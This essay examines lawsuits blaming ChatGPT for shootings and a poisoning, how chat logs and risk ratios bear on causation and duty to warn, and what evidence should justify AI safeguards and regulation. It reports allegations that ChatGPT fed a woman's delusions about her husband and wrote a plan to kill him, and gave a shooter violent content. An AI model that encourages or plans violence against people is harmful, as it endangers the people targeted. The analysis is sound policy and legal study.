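OpenAI says ChatGPT only provided factual information and is not responsible for the shooting, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The court does not seem to have ruled on that request by early December 2026. In September, a federal judge sent Florida's own suit against OpenAI back to state court, in a ruling about which court should hear the case (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

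The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, mainly concern what OpenAI knew. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company had banned it without telling the police. She then opened a second account. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that others in the company overruled them. OpenAI disputes this version of its decision, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for not alerting the police.

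Some of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, a claim about ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI also denies having a therapist's duty to warn. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company has also argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are.

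In the latest ruling in these cases, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley considered OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations secret and allowed only narrow redactions to the court documents that quote them. The redactions include any guidance on making weapons. She called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" when the media had already published so much, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable, and left the treatment of the complete logs for later.

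In North Carolina, James Gates sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an alleged poisoning that he survived the previous year, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports that Gates alleges ChatGPT fuelled his estranged wife's delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing after a divorce, and then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. There seems to be no ruling in this case either. Gates makes two separate claims, that ChatGPT changed his wife's motives and that it then helped her plan to kill him, and one could be true without the other.

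### What a chat log can and can't show

After earlier shootings, investigators might find violent games in the attacker's home, but that didn't show which games the attacker had played, how often, or what effect they had. A chat log is much better evidence because it records what the user asked, what the chatbot answered, and when.

The order of events in a chat log is especially useful. If a user bought a weapon before mentioning violence to a chatbot, the chatbot can't have prompted the purchase. If a user began by asking about divorce and the chatbot was the first to suggest that her husband was hiding money, it probably contributed to that suspicion. And if an attacker changed an unusual detail of a plan an hour after the chatbot suggested the change, the suggestion almost certainly influenced him. In the *Paladin* case, the publisher conceded, for one stage of the case, that its manual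 had assisted the killer. Without that concession, a jury would have had to infer the manual's role from the details of the murders, an inference that a chat log often makes unnecessary.

But a log can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot. Someone who asked when a campus is busiest might have looked it up, asked another chatbot, or already known roughly the answer. Investigators can check some of this by seeing whether an ordinary search would have returned the same information, putting the same questions to other models, and looking for earlier threats in diaries and messages to friends.

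A log may also be incomplete. OpenAI says that after several cautious responses, Van Rootselaar complained about the newer ChatGPT and wrote that she would use another AI model. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If this is right, the safeguards may have stopped ChatGPT from helping her further, but her ChatGPT log would not include any responses she got from another model.

Both sides can also quote the chat log selectively. OpenAI accuses the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs of doing so, but its own figure of 1,800 refusals doesn't show how many dangerous requests the chatbot answered. Refusing 1,800 of 1,900 such requests would be more reassuring than refusing 1,800 of 10,000, and even one answer could matter if it solved the problem that was holding the attacker up. An investigator needs the whole log, including the harmless conversations, to judge the chatbot's influence.

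The relevant comparison with what would have happened without the chatbot also depends on the claim. Suppose an attacker has already decided to shoot people at ten o'clock, but waits until noon on a chatbot's advice and kills two people. If he would have killed two different people at ten, the advice didn't change the number of deaths, and a study of expected harm would show no effect. But the advice did cause the deaths of these two victims, who would otherwise have lived. A family's lawsuit concerns those particular deaths, so it can succeed on causation even if the chatbot made the attack no more likely and no worse.

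### Why a failure to warn is a different claim

The claim that OpenAI should have warned the police about Van Rootselaar could succeed even if ChatGPT had refused every request and had no influence on her. Suppose a hotel guest tells the receptionist that he is going to kill his brother, the receptionist tells nobody, and the guest carries out the killing. Nothing the receptionist said caused the murder, but a call to the police might have prevented it.

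The refusals therefore help answer the claim of aiding and abetting, but not the claim about warning. They might help the plaintiffs, since repeated refusals suggest that the system repeatedly detected danger. Whether they do depends on when the refusals occurred, because OpenAI says it did not learn of the second account until after the shooting.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the alleged cause is the company's silence. The plaintiffs would have to show that a warning in June 2025 would probably have prevented an attack eight months later. British Columbia claims in its suit that it would have, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The best evidence would be about what the police already knew, whether they could lawfully have acted on the conversations, and what they usually do with such reports. Persuasion experiments and uplift trials have no bearing on any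 of this.

Before causation matters, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI had a duty to warn. The usual comparison is with *Tarasoff*, in which California's highest court held in 1976 that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. An article published by the radio station AM 590 The Answer argues that such a duty may be easier to justify for AI companies, because therapists are bound by much stricter confidentiality rules. But it also points out that even trained professionals find violence hard to predict. A therapist can question a patient face to face, whereas a company has to pick out real threats from an enormous number of conversations that include fiction, jokes and angry exaggeration.

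### When a cause is more likely than not

For claims that outputs caused an attack, statistics about groups can help to estimate the probability in a single case. Suppose that ten in every million people commit a certain kind of attack each year without some exposure, and 12 in every million similar people do with it. The risk ratio (RR) is 1.2. Of the 12 attacks, two would not have happened without the exposure, which is 17%. In general:

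share of exposed cases due to the exposure = 1 − 1/RR

| Attacks per million without exposure | Attacks per million with exposure | Risk ratio | Share due to the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 17% |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 80% |

In most civil cases, plaintiffs must show that their claim is more likely than not to be true, meaning a probability above 50%. If a court knew nothing about an attacker except the exposure, the risk ratio would have to be above 2 to meet that standard. Some American courts have used this reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals.

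Hull and colleagues' study of schoolchildren shows how hard the standard is to meet. Frequent players of violent games were about 1.9 times as likely as other children to be sent to the principal's office for fighting. Even if games caused the whole difference, they would account for only 47% of the frequent players who were sent there. For any one of those children, it would be slightly more likely than not that the games made no difference.

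The standard can therefore give odd results for a population. If chatbots raised their users' rate of attacks by a fifth (a risk ratio of 1.2), they would cause one in six of those users' attacks. That would be a serious harm, but no victim could win on the statistics alone. If the risk ratio were 2.1, every victim could win on the statistics alone, although almost half the attacks would have happened anyway.

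The formula also assumes that the exposure never prevents an attack. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's users would have attacked someone if the chatbot had not existed. The chatbot talks 30 of them out of it but persuades 30 users who would not otherwise have attacked anyone. The total is still 100, so the risk ratio is 1 and the formula gives a share of zero, even though the chatbot caused 30 of the attacks. Chatbots could easily have both effects, since the same model may calm one user and encourage another.

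Evidence about the individual can also change the probability that the chatbot caused the attack. A chat log of a calm person becoming violent over weeks of encouragement would raise it well above the group's average, and a detailed plan written before the first conversation would lower it. But a court can't estimate that average without a risk ratio.

No such ratio exists for chatbots and violence. Researchers would need to know how often similar people attack someone with and without chatbots, but users and non-users differ in age, wealth and many other ways. Serious attacks are also rare. And chatbot conversations vary so much that a single ratio would be little help in judging a case where a chatbot had encouraged a user to attack someone.

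### The missing denominator

The Tom's Guide article *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* calls the North Carolina case the tenth homicide that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting in less than two years. The victim survived, so the count must include at least one attempt. To interpret the count, readers also need to know how many comparable users there are and how many attacks to expect among them if chatbots had no effect.

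More than a billion people use AI, so some attackers will have used a chatbot even if chatbots cause no attacks. If one in every 100,000 of a billion users killed someone each year, as they would have done without AI, there would be 10,000 killers. If only one in 100 of them discussed the crime with a chatbot beforehand, investigators could find 100 alarming logs a year, although chatbots had caused none of the killings.

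Ten accusations are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with a large one, because most such conversations may never come to light. Police may not look for them, and relatives may not know they exist. More lawsuits would not show which is true, because people sue after an attack, not after a similar conversation that led to no violence.

AI companies hold much of the missing information. They can find other users who wrote about hurting someone, see whether the model refused, helped or encouraged them, and check which version of the model each person used. They also know how many accounts they flagged, banned or reported to the police. A court can order a company to hand over conversations in bulk. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that a judge in a copyright case brought by newspapers required OpenAI to produce 20 million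 logs with identifying details removed. A sample like that would help show how unusual an attacker's conversations were, but it could not show which users later attacked someone, because nobody could match the logs to police records without names.

Changes to a model might allow a better comparison. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for the shooter to get violent content, which OpenAI disputes. Suppose 50,000 users wrote about wanting to hurt someone in the year before such an update, and 10 of them attacked somebody. In the year after it, 20 of another 50,000 did. The risk ratio is 2, which would suggest that the update accounted for half of the later attacks. But with so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.3, so the share due to the update could be anything from zero to 77%. The two groups might also differ, for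 instance if the update attracted violent users or drove them away.

### Earlier suits over songs and games

Families blamed the media for deaths long before chatbots existed. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* describes suicide-related lawsuits against the musician Ozzy Osbourne in 1985, the band Judas Priest in 1990, the makers of the online game *EverQuest* in 2002 and Netflix in 2021. It says such suits generally failed because the First Amendment protected the works and because plaintiffs could not easily show that a song, game or programme had caused the death.

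Both obstacles remain, but they have changed. A federal judge refused to dismiss, on free speech grounds, a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a 14-year-old's suicide. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a model's output is speech. The widow in the Florida State University case likewise argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Higher courts may disagree and treat outputs as speech, in which case plaintiffs will have to deal with the protection for advocacy in *Brandenburg*.

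Plaintiffs trying to prove causation now have chat logs. A songwriter writes for a general audience and never learns what a particular listener is planning, whereas a chatbot answers one user and its maker can read the conversation. The logs make it easier to show what the user received and what the company could have known, but the words still have to be interpreted. The Freethink article, which is sceptical of the Character.AI suit, argues that people have quoted one of the chatbot's replies without the part that urged the boy not to consider suicide.

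Judges have let some chatbot cases continue without deciding whether the chatbot caused any harm. In April 2026, a judge allowed a suit over a murder-suicide to proceed over OpenAI's objection that the family had filed a separate suit in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Such rulings are weak evidence that the allegations are true.

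### When companies should report violent plans

Lawmakers could require warnings without waiting for courts to decide what chatbots cause. *Between 988 and 911*, a paper from the NYU Center on Tech Policy named after the American numbers for mental health crises and emergencies, proposes a framework that separates a company's own response to a user from a report to the authorities. After human review, companies would report credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities. They would have discretion over conversations that were worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct some users in crisis to 988. Covered companies would have to publish and follow a policy for such cases, but would have no general duty to monitor users.

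Human review matters because even a good automated system would raise many false alarms. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts a year and ten of them belong to future attackers. If it reports every account, the police receive 999 false alarms for each real one. If reviewers narrow the list to 100 accounts that include five of the attackers, the ratio falls to 19 to one, but the police never hear about the other five. Each false alarm may send the police to someone who was writing a novel or was ill and needed a doctor.

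A California bill took a different approach for companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. According to an analysis published by the California State Assembly, a user's statement that reasonably indicated an intent to harm themselves or others would trigger a warning encouraging them to seek human support. After a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. This would interrupt a conversation that was feeding the user's anger, which a police report might not do. But it could also cut off a user whom the chatbot was calming down, and a determined user could switch to another chatbot.

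It isn't clear that the NYU proposal would have required a report about Van Rootselaar. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's investigators considered the threat credible, while OpenAI decided it did not meet the company's threshold for a referral. She attacked eight months later, so reviewers in June 2025 might reasonably have concluded that nothing was imminent. Dropping "imminent" from the standard would catch more people who plan slowly, but it would also produce many more reports about people who will never attack anyone.

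## How much evidence a decision needs

Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain believes the day will probably stay dry, but may still take an umbrella because carrying one is easy and getting soaked is unpleasant. Believing a claim and acting on it can therefore require different amounts of evidence. Scalia and Breyer disagreed in *Brown* about how much evidence is needed to act, and developers and legislators now face the same question with AI models.

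### Weighing the harm against the cost

A simple rule is to restrict something when:

probability that it is harmful × harm the restriction would prevent > cost of the restriction

A restriction usually prevents only part of the total harm, because people find substitutes. Its downsides include whatever people have to give up and the expense of enforcement.

A filter on dangerous biology questions is a cheap safeguard against a catastrophe, so a developer could be right to install one even if it thinks the model is almost certainly harmless. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median forecast implied that a fivefold uplift for novices would add about 400 expected deaths a year, if each major outbreak killed 100,000 people. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model gives that much uplift, and otherwise it gives none. Assume also that the filter would prevent half of the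 added deaths and cost $20 million a year, including the lost work of biologists whose legitimate questions it blocks. It would then prevent 0.1 × 400 × 0.5 = 20 expected deaths a year. If society is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death, that is worth $200 million, or ten times the cost. The filter would break even if the chance of uplift were only 1%.

The developer can also remove the filter if later research is reassuring, and the only losses will be those incurred until then, whereas nobody can undo an epidemic. This is a good reason to act early, provided that someone reviews the later research, since without that review the filter is effectively permanent.

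The result can be very different for a limit on lawful speech. Suppose a legislature is considering a law to stop chatbots from writing violent stories for adults. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the stories cause 1,000 extra minor assaults a year, such as shoves. Most readers would switch to novels and films, so the law would prevent only a fifth of any such assaults. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 60 fewer assaults a year. If ten million people value the stories at $5 a year each, the law costs them $50 million a year, or more than $800,000 for each assault it prevents.

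Even if the legislature were certain that the stories caused 1,000 assaults, preventing them would cost $250,000 per assault. Research confirming the number of assaults would therefore not help it decide on this law, although research that found a much larger effect might. The calculation also leaves out drawbacks of the law that are hard to express in dollars, such as giving officials the power to decide which stories are acceptable. American courts don't weigh such laws by expected value anyway, as *Brown* shows.

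### Catastrophes that anyone can imagine

A well-known weakness of multiplying probability by harm is that a large enough imagined catastrophe can outweigh anything. If someone claims there is a one-in-a-billion chance that chatbots' poetry will kill all eight billion people, the expected harm is eight deaths, and nobody can prove that the probability is lower. But someone else could claim there is the same chance that the poetry will save everyone, so the same reasoning supports both banning and subsidizing it.

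*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that probabilities of disaster from artificial general intelligence are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them.

Two requirements limit the problem. First, someone must have shown that the main steps towards the harm can happen. Nobody has shown this for poetry. For biological weapons the evidence is incomplete but much stronger, since models answer difficult laboratory questions, some novices can do the basic laboratory work, and a few people have carried out biological attacks. Second, a developer must announce in advance which test result would lead it to add or remove a safeguard, so that it can't quietly change the standard out of fear or commercial pressure once the result is in. It can still change the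 standard openly, as Anthropic did with its virus-protocol trial, but then it has to explain why.

Requiring a mechanism is less strict than requiring past harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that evidence for policy can include theoretical predictions, simulations and comparisons with earlier cases, as well as observed harm. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who point out that researchers predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone detected it, and that the prediction led people to look for it. Requiring a mechanism could still exclude a real danger whose mechanism nobody understands yet, though it is hard to design a sensible safeguard against such a danger.

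### How the American Psychological Association stated the evidence

Legislators and parents rarely read studies, so they depend on institutions to tell them what the evidence shows. The American Psychological Association has tried several times to summarize the evidence on violent games, and journalists and psychologists have disputed what its summaries meant.

The American Psychological Association (APA) linked violent games to aggression in a 2005 policy statement, then appointed a task force to review newer research. In 2013, 238 scholars criticized the project in an open letter. According to Game Informer's *APA Responds To Aggression Study Criticisms From More Than 200 Psychology Academics* (2015), the scholars feared that relying on an average effect size would hide inconsistent results and failed replications.

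The task force's 2015 report covered studies published from 2009 to 2013. The task force concluded that violent games were linked to aggression, but found too few studies to examine a link with crime. Game Informer reported this as "no apparent link to violent action", which wrongly suggests that the task force had enough research to look for a link and found none.

Mark Appelbaum, who chaired the task force, defended the report. He said that the average effect was very similar to those in earlier meta-analyses, that the results showed no growing trend, and that a meta-analysis prevents one or two unusual studies from dominating. Ferguson replied that the task force had missed a growing trend towards null results because it had excluded most of the null studies.

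The sceptics' reanalysis, *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force*, found negligible links between violent games and aggressive behaviour, small links with aggressive thoughts and feelings, and stronger links with desensitization. It also found signs that weak methods and researchers' expectations had inflated the effects, especially in experiments. Ferguson said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression* that the evidence had not been sufficient to support the task force's 2015 conclusions.

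Appelbaum's argument from consistency is fairly weak, because a bias that affected both older and newer studies would also produce similar averages. But the reanalysis depends on which studies it includes, and sceptics chose them. Its result for desensitization is more convincing because it doesn't suit their position.

In 2020 the association updated its position after reviewing more recent studies. The new report described the effect as "consistent and, on average, small", according to Gamepur. The resolution gave yelling and pushing as examples of the behaviour. The association warned that attributing violence to games "is not scientifically sound" and draws attention away from other factors. McAloon (2020), in *APA*, explains that the new wording was meant to stop lawmakers and the media from misstating the earlier findings.

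Some news coverage misstated the new findings. In its resolution, the APA said there was insufficient evidence of a causal link between violent games and violent behaviour. GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour* reported this as a position that there is no causal link. *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) argues that the statement is reasonable if read carefully, but that authoritative statements of this kind can muddle public understanding.

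Drummond and colleagues wanted the association to be more open about how small the effects are. Ferguson, a fellow of the association, argues in KQED's *Stop blaming video games for mass killings* that such bodies exist mainly to promote a profession, and that the public may mistake this promotion for objective science. His argument is a reason to check the association's statements, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

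The 2015 and 2020 positions are compatible. Both linked games to aggression, and neither claimed that games cause violent crime. The association could have prevented much of the confusion by saying something like: "Players of violent games are slightly more aggressive on average, mostly in minor ways. We are unsure how much of this difference the games cause. There is too little research to say whether they affect violent crime."

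The association could then have given its advice separately. Przybylski and Weinstein note that it warned parents to limit children's play as a precaution, whereas reviews for the Australian and Swedish governments found no evidence that would justify action. Limiting one child's play is a minor restriction, and a parent can change it the next week. Evidence that is much too weak to justify legislation could therefore be enough for a parent to act on.

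### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

People who want "evidence-based AI policy" disagree about how much evidence regulation requires. Casper and colleagues collected several calls for strong evidence. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers commit heavily. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until people understood the marginal risks of AI. Members of Congress opposed a California safety bill, saying there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

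Casper and colleagues reply that such demands can prevent anyone from collecting the evidence. Companies control much of the information about their models and have little reason to publish the worst of it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

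Demanding proof before acting can be a mistake or a sensible precaution, depending on how much harm would come from acting needlessly and how much from waiting too long. Sceptics who demanded better evidence about violent games were right that published experiments had overstated the effects, and the laws they opposed would have restricted speech for a small and doubtful benefit. With tobacco, a great many people died because action was delayed.

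Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their models, from process regulation, which governs how developers work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule about nutrition labels is process regulation. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces evidence. They list 15 process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, reports on harm after release, and whistleblower protection.

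They describe the cost of process regulation as low. That seems right for registration, but less clearly so for outside assessments, which could be expensive for a small developer. They acknowledge that the information could lead to stricter rules later, but argue that a democratic society doesn't need protection from its own access to information.

Bommasani now seems closer to this position than he did in the 2024 statement. In 2025 he and a larger group recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, monitor harm afterwards and protect outside researchers. They also proposed agreeing in advance on which policy should follow from which evidence. People who disagree about whether models will soon help novices make weapons could still agree on what to do if a trial showed that models do help.

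The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that governments can help by setting up reporting systems that generate evidence.

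Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which studies technology for the state legislature, recommended acting before the evidence is complete. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), JCOTS weighed the risk of doing nothing about emotional harm from chatbots against the risk of passing untested laws. It drew three lessons from social media: companies' voluntary commitments had been largely ineffective, scientific evidence alone could not provide timely solutions, and a lack of public data had delayed action.

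The lessons about voluntary commitments and missing data are good arguments for process regulation. The claim that science is too slow is more dangerous when used alone, because supporters of California's law on violent games could have made it too. JCOTS limits the danger by recommending that the legislature review the effects of any law it passes. A review will be much more informative if someone measures the harm before the law takes effect.

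### Acting before a trial is finished

Even a well-run trial may finish too late for the decision it was supposed to inform. Righetti drew five lessons for METR from the laboratory trial in Boston:

1. Rigorous trials don't fit release schedules, because companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. They should keep using benchmarks for every model, and researchers should run a trial about every six months to check what the benchmarks mean.
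2. Skilled staff are scarcer than money, especially people who can organize a trial. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year.
3. Other important questions, such as whether models help teams of experts, will be harder to study, so researchers should start testing methods now.
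4. A trial is only one source of evidence, and transparent methods and forecasts recorded in advance make its results easier to interpret.
5. Developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Filters take months to develop, and using them early gives developers time to reduce the number of legitimate questions they block.

The plan for trials every six months relies on releases being reversible. If a trial finds a problem with a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can tighten the model's safeguards. Righetti acknowledges that the plan doesn't work when the danger between trials would be too great, or for models that a company can't withdraw. The developer of a downloadable model therefore needs the evidence before release.

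In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model crossed the threshold for these safeguards, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would meaningfully help novices.

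Requiring a safeguard whenever harm can't be ruled out puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe. That is sensible when the safeguard has few drawbacks and the possible harm is enormous. But no trial can rule out every effect, however small, so if "we can't rule it out" were enough to justify any measure, developers could never release anything. They need to say how large an effect they are trying to rule out.

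### Choosing the smallest effect that matters

An equivalence test requires researchers to do this. Before collecting data, they choose the smallest effect that would matter. If the whole confidence interval lies below it, they conclude that any harmful effect is too small to matter. If the whole interval lies above it, the effect is large enough to matter, and if the interval includes it, the study has not settled the question. (A full equivalence test also checks for a large effect in the opposite direction.)

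Przybylski and Weinstein used this approach in their study of British teenagers and suggested it as a standard for research on newer technologies, including AI. But they tested against a correlation of about .21, which came from earlier surveys and isn't necessarily the smallest that matters to parents. The Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data* reports that researchers on violent games still haven't agreed on how large an effect must be to be meaningful.

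The decision rule can supply one. Under the earlier assumptions, a twofold uplift for novices adds about 100 expected deaths a year, a threefold uplift 200 and a fivefold uplift 400. The $20 million filter prevents half of these deaths, so it is worth its cost if the model raises novices' success by at least 4%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 100,000 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an effect that small when the model has no effect. Waiting for such a trial before installing the filter would make no sense.

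Suppose withholding the model altogether would prevent all the added deaths but deprive the public of benefits worth $2 billion a year. Withholding it would then be worthwhile only if the uplift were more than threefold. In the Boston trial, the interval for the core tasks ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes a threefold uplift for those models and novices. The trial could therefore count against withholding the model even if it were far too small to justify removing a filter. The dollar figures are invented and the forecasts are very uncertain, but any estimate of this kind would show that different decisions require trials of different sizes.

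Opponents can choose the smallest effect that matters together, in a joint study. For AI, a developer and one of its critics could agree on the participants, the task, the main outcome and the analysis before a trial begins. Each would also write down which result would change their mind. Hilgard and Gentile tried to do this for violent games with their planned replication.

In a joint study, the two sides may settle on a compromise that neither fully trusts, or one of them may raise a new objection after the results go against it. But the study can be useful even if they never agree on the probability of a catastrophe, as long as they agree on what the developer should do in response to each result.

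### A standard for each claim

People who say an AI model is dangerous may be making any of four claims, which require different evidence and can support different decisions.

| Claim | Suitable design | Common error in research on violent media | Result that would count against it | Decisions it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output is actionable | Experts judge whole conversations, or a technician follows the instructions using safe materials | Judging content by how violent it looks | The instructions fail, or the user could easily have found equally good help elsewhere | Narrow filters, further trials |
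| The model raises task success | Randomized trial against the internet alone, with a preset main outcome | Choosing a score afterwards, or treating a small null result as proof of no effect | The confidence interval lies below the smallest effect that matters | Stronger safeguards, restricted access, a delayed release |
| The model raises attempts or willingness | Randomized comparison of ordinary and safer replies, measuring actions where possible | Treating a mild proxy, such as a noise blast, as violence | A large study rules out the smallest effect that matters, including among hostile users | Changes to the model's replies, warnings, limits on long conversations |
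| The model raises harm in the world | Natural experiment using records of crime or fraud | Inferring a cause from long-term trends, or from cases without a comparison | Harm stays the same when access changes, in a study large enough to detect a change | Costly or lasting restrictions, including limits on lawful speech |

These decisions are rough guides, because the downsides of acting still matter. If a warning has no downside, a developer could reasonably add it on much weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Evidence for one claim also doesn't establish the others.

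Some decisions can be made before there is evidence of harm in the world. For common crimes, such as assault or fraud, researchers can look for that evidence, and a legislature that wants a burdensome restriction should normally expect them to look. For a deliberate epidemic, the first clear evidence might be the epidemic itself, so a developer has to rely on evidence about instructions and task success, combined with an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. Because that estimate is so uncertain, it supports low-burden, reversible safeguards much better than permanent bans.

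Results that count against a claim matter as much as those that support it. If a developer says a trial will decide whether it needs a safeguard, but can't name a result that would lead it to remove the safeguard, the trial isn't really part of the decision. The same is true if it can't name a result that would lead it to add one.

### What the law requires developers to show

Current laws mostly require developers to show how they have assessed and reduced risks, and set few standards for the results. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. These risks include a model giving expert-level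 help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Neither law specifies how much uplift a trial must be able to rule out.

These requirements are largely process regulation, much of it recent. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the EU had adopted nine of their 15 measures in full and five in part. The US federal government had adopted only one, an AI safety institute.

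American states have been more active on chatbots. JCOTS counted almost 100 bills in more than 30 states in 2026, and 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. Most of this legislation concerns dependence, self-harm and delusions, so it provides little guidance on how to show whether a model makes users violent.

Developers therefore still decide for themselves which risks are acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to check these decisions before a release. A drug company normally has to convince a regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Lawmakers could take a smaller step by requiring developers to publish the largest harmful effect that each of their trials failed to rule out. A developer that reported "no significant uplift" would also have to disclose that its trial did not rule out, for example, a fourfold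 increase in success.
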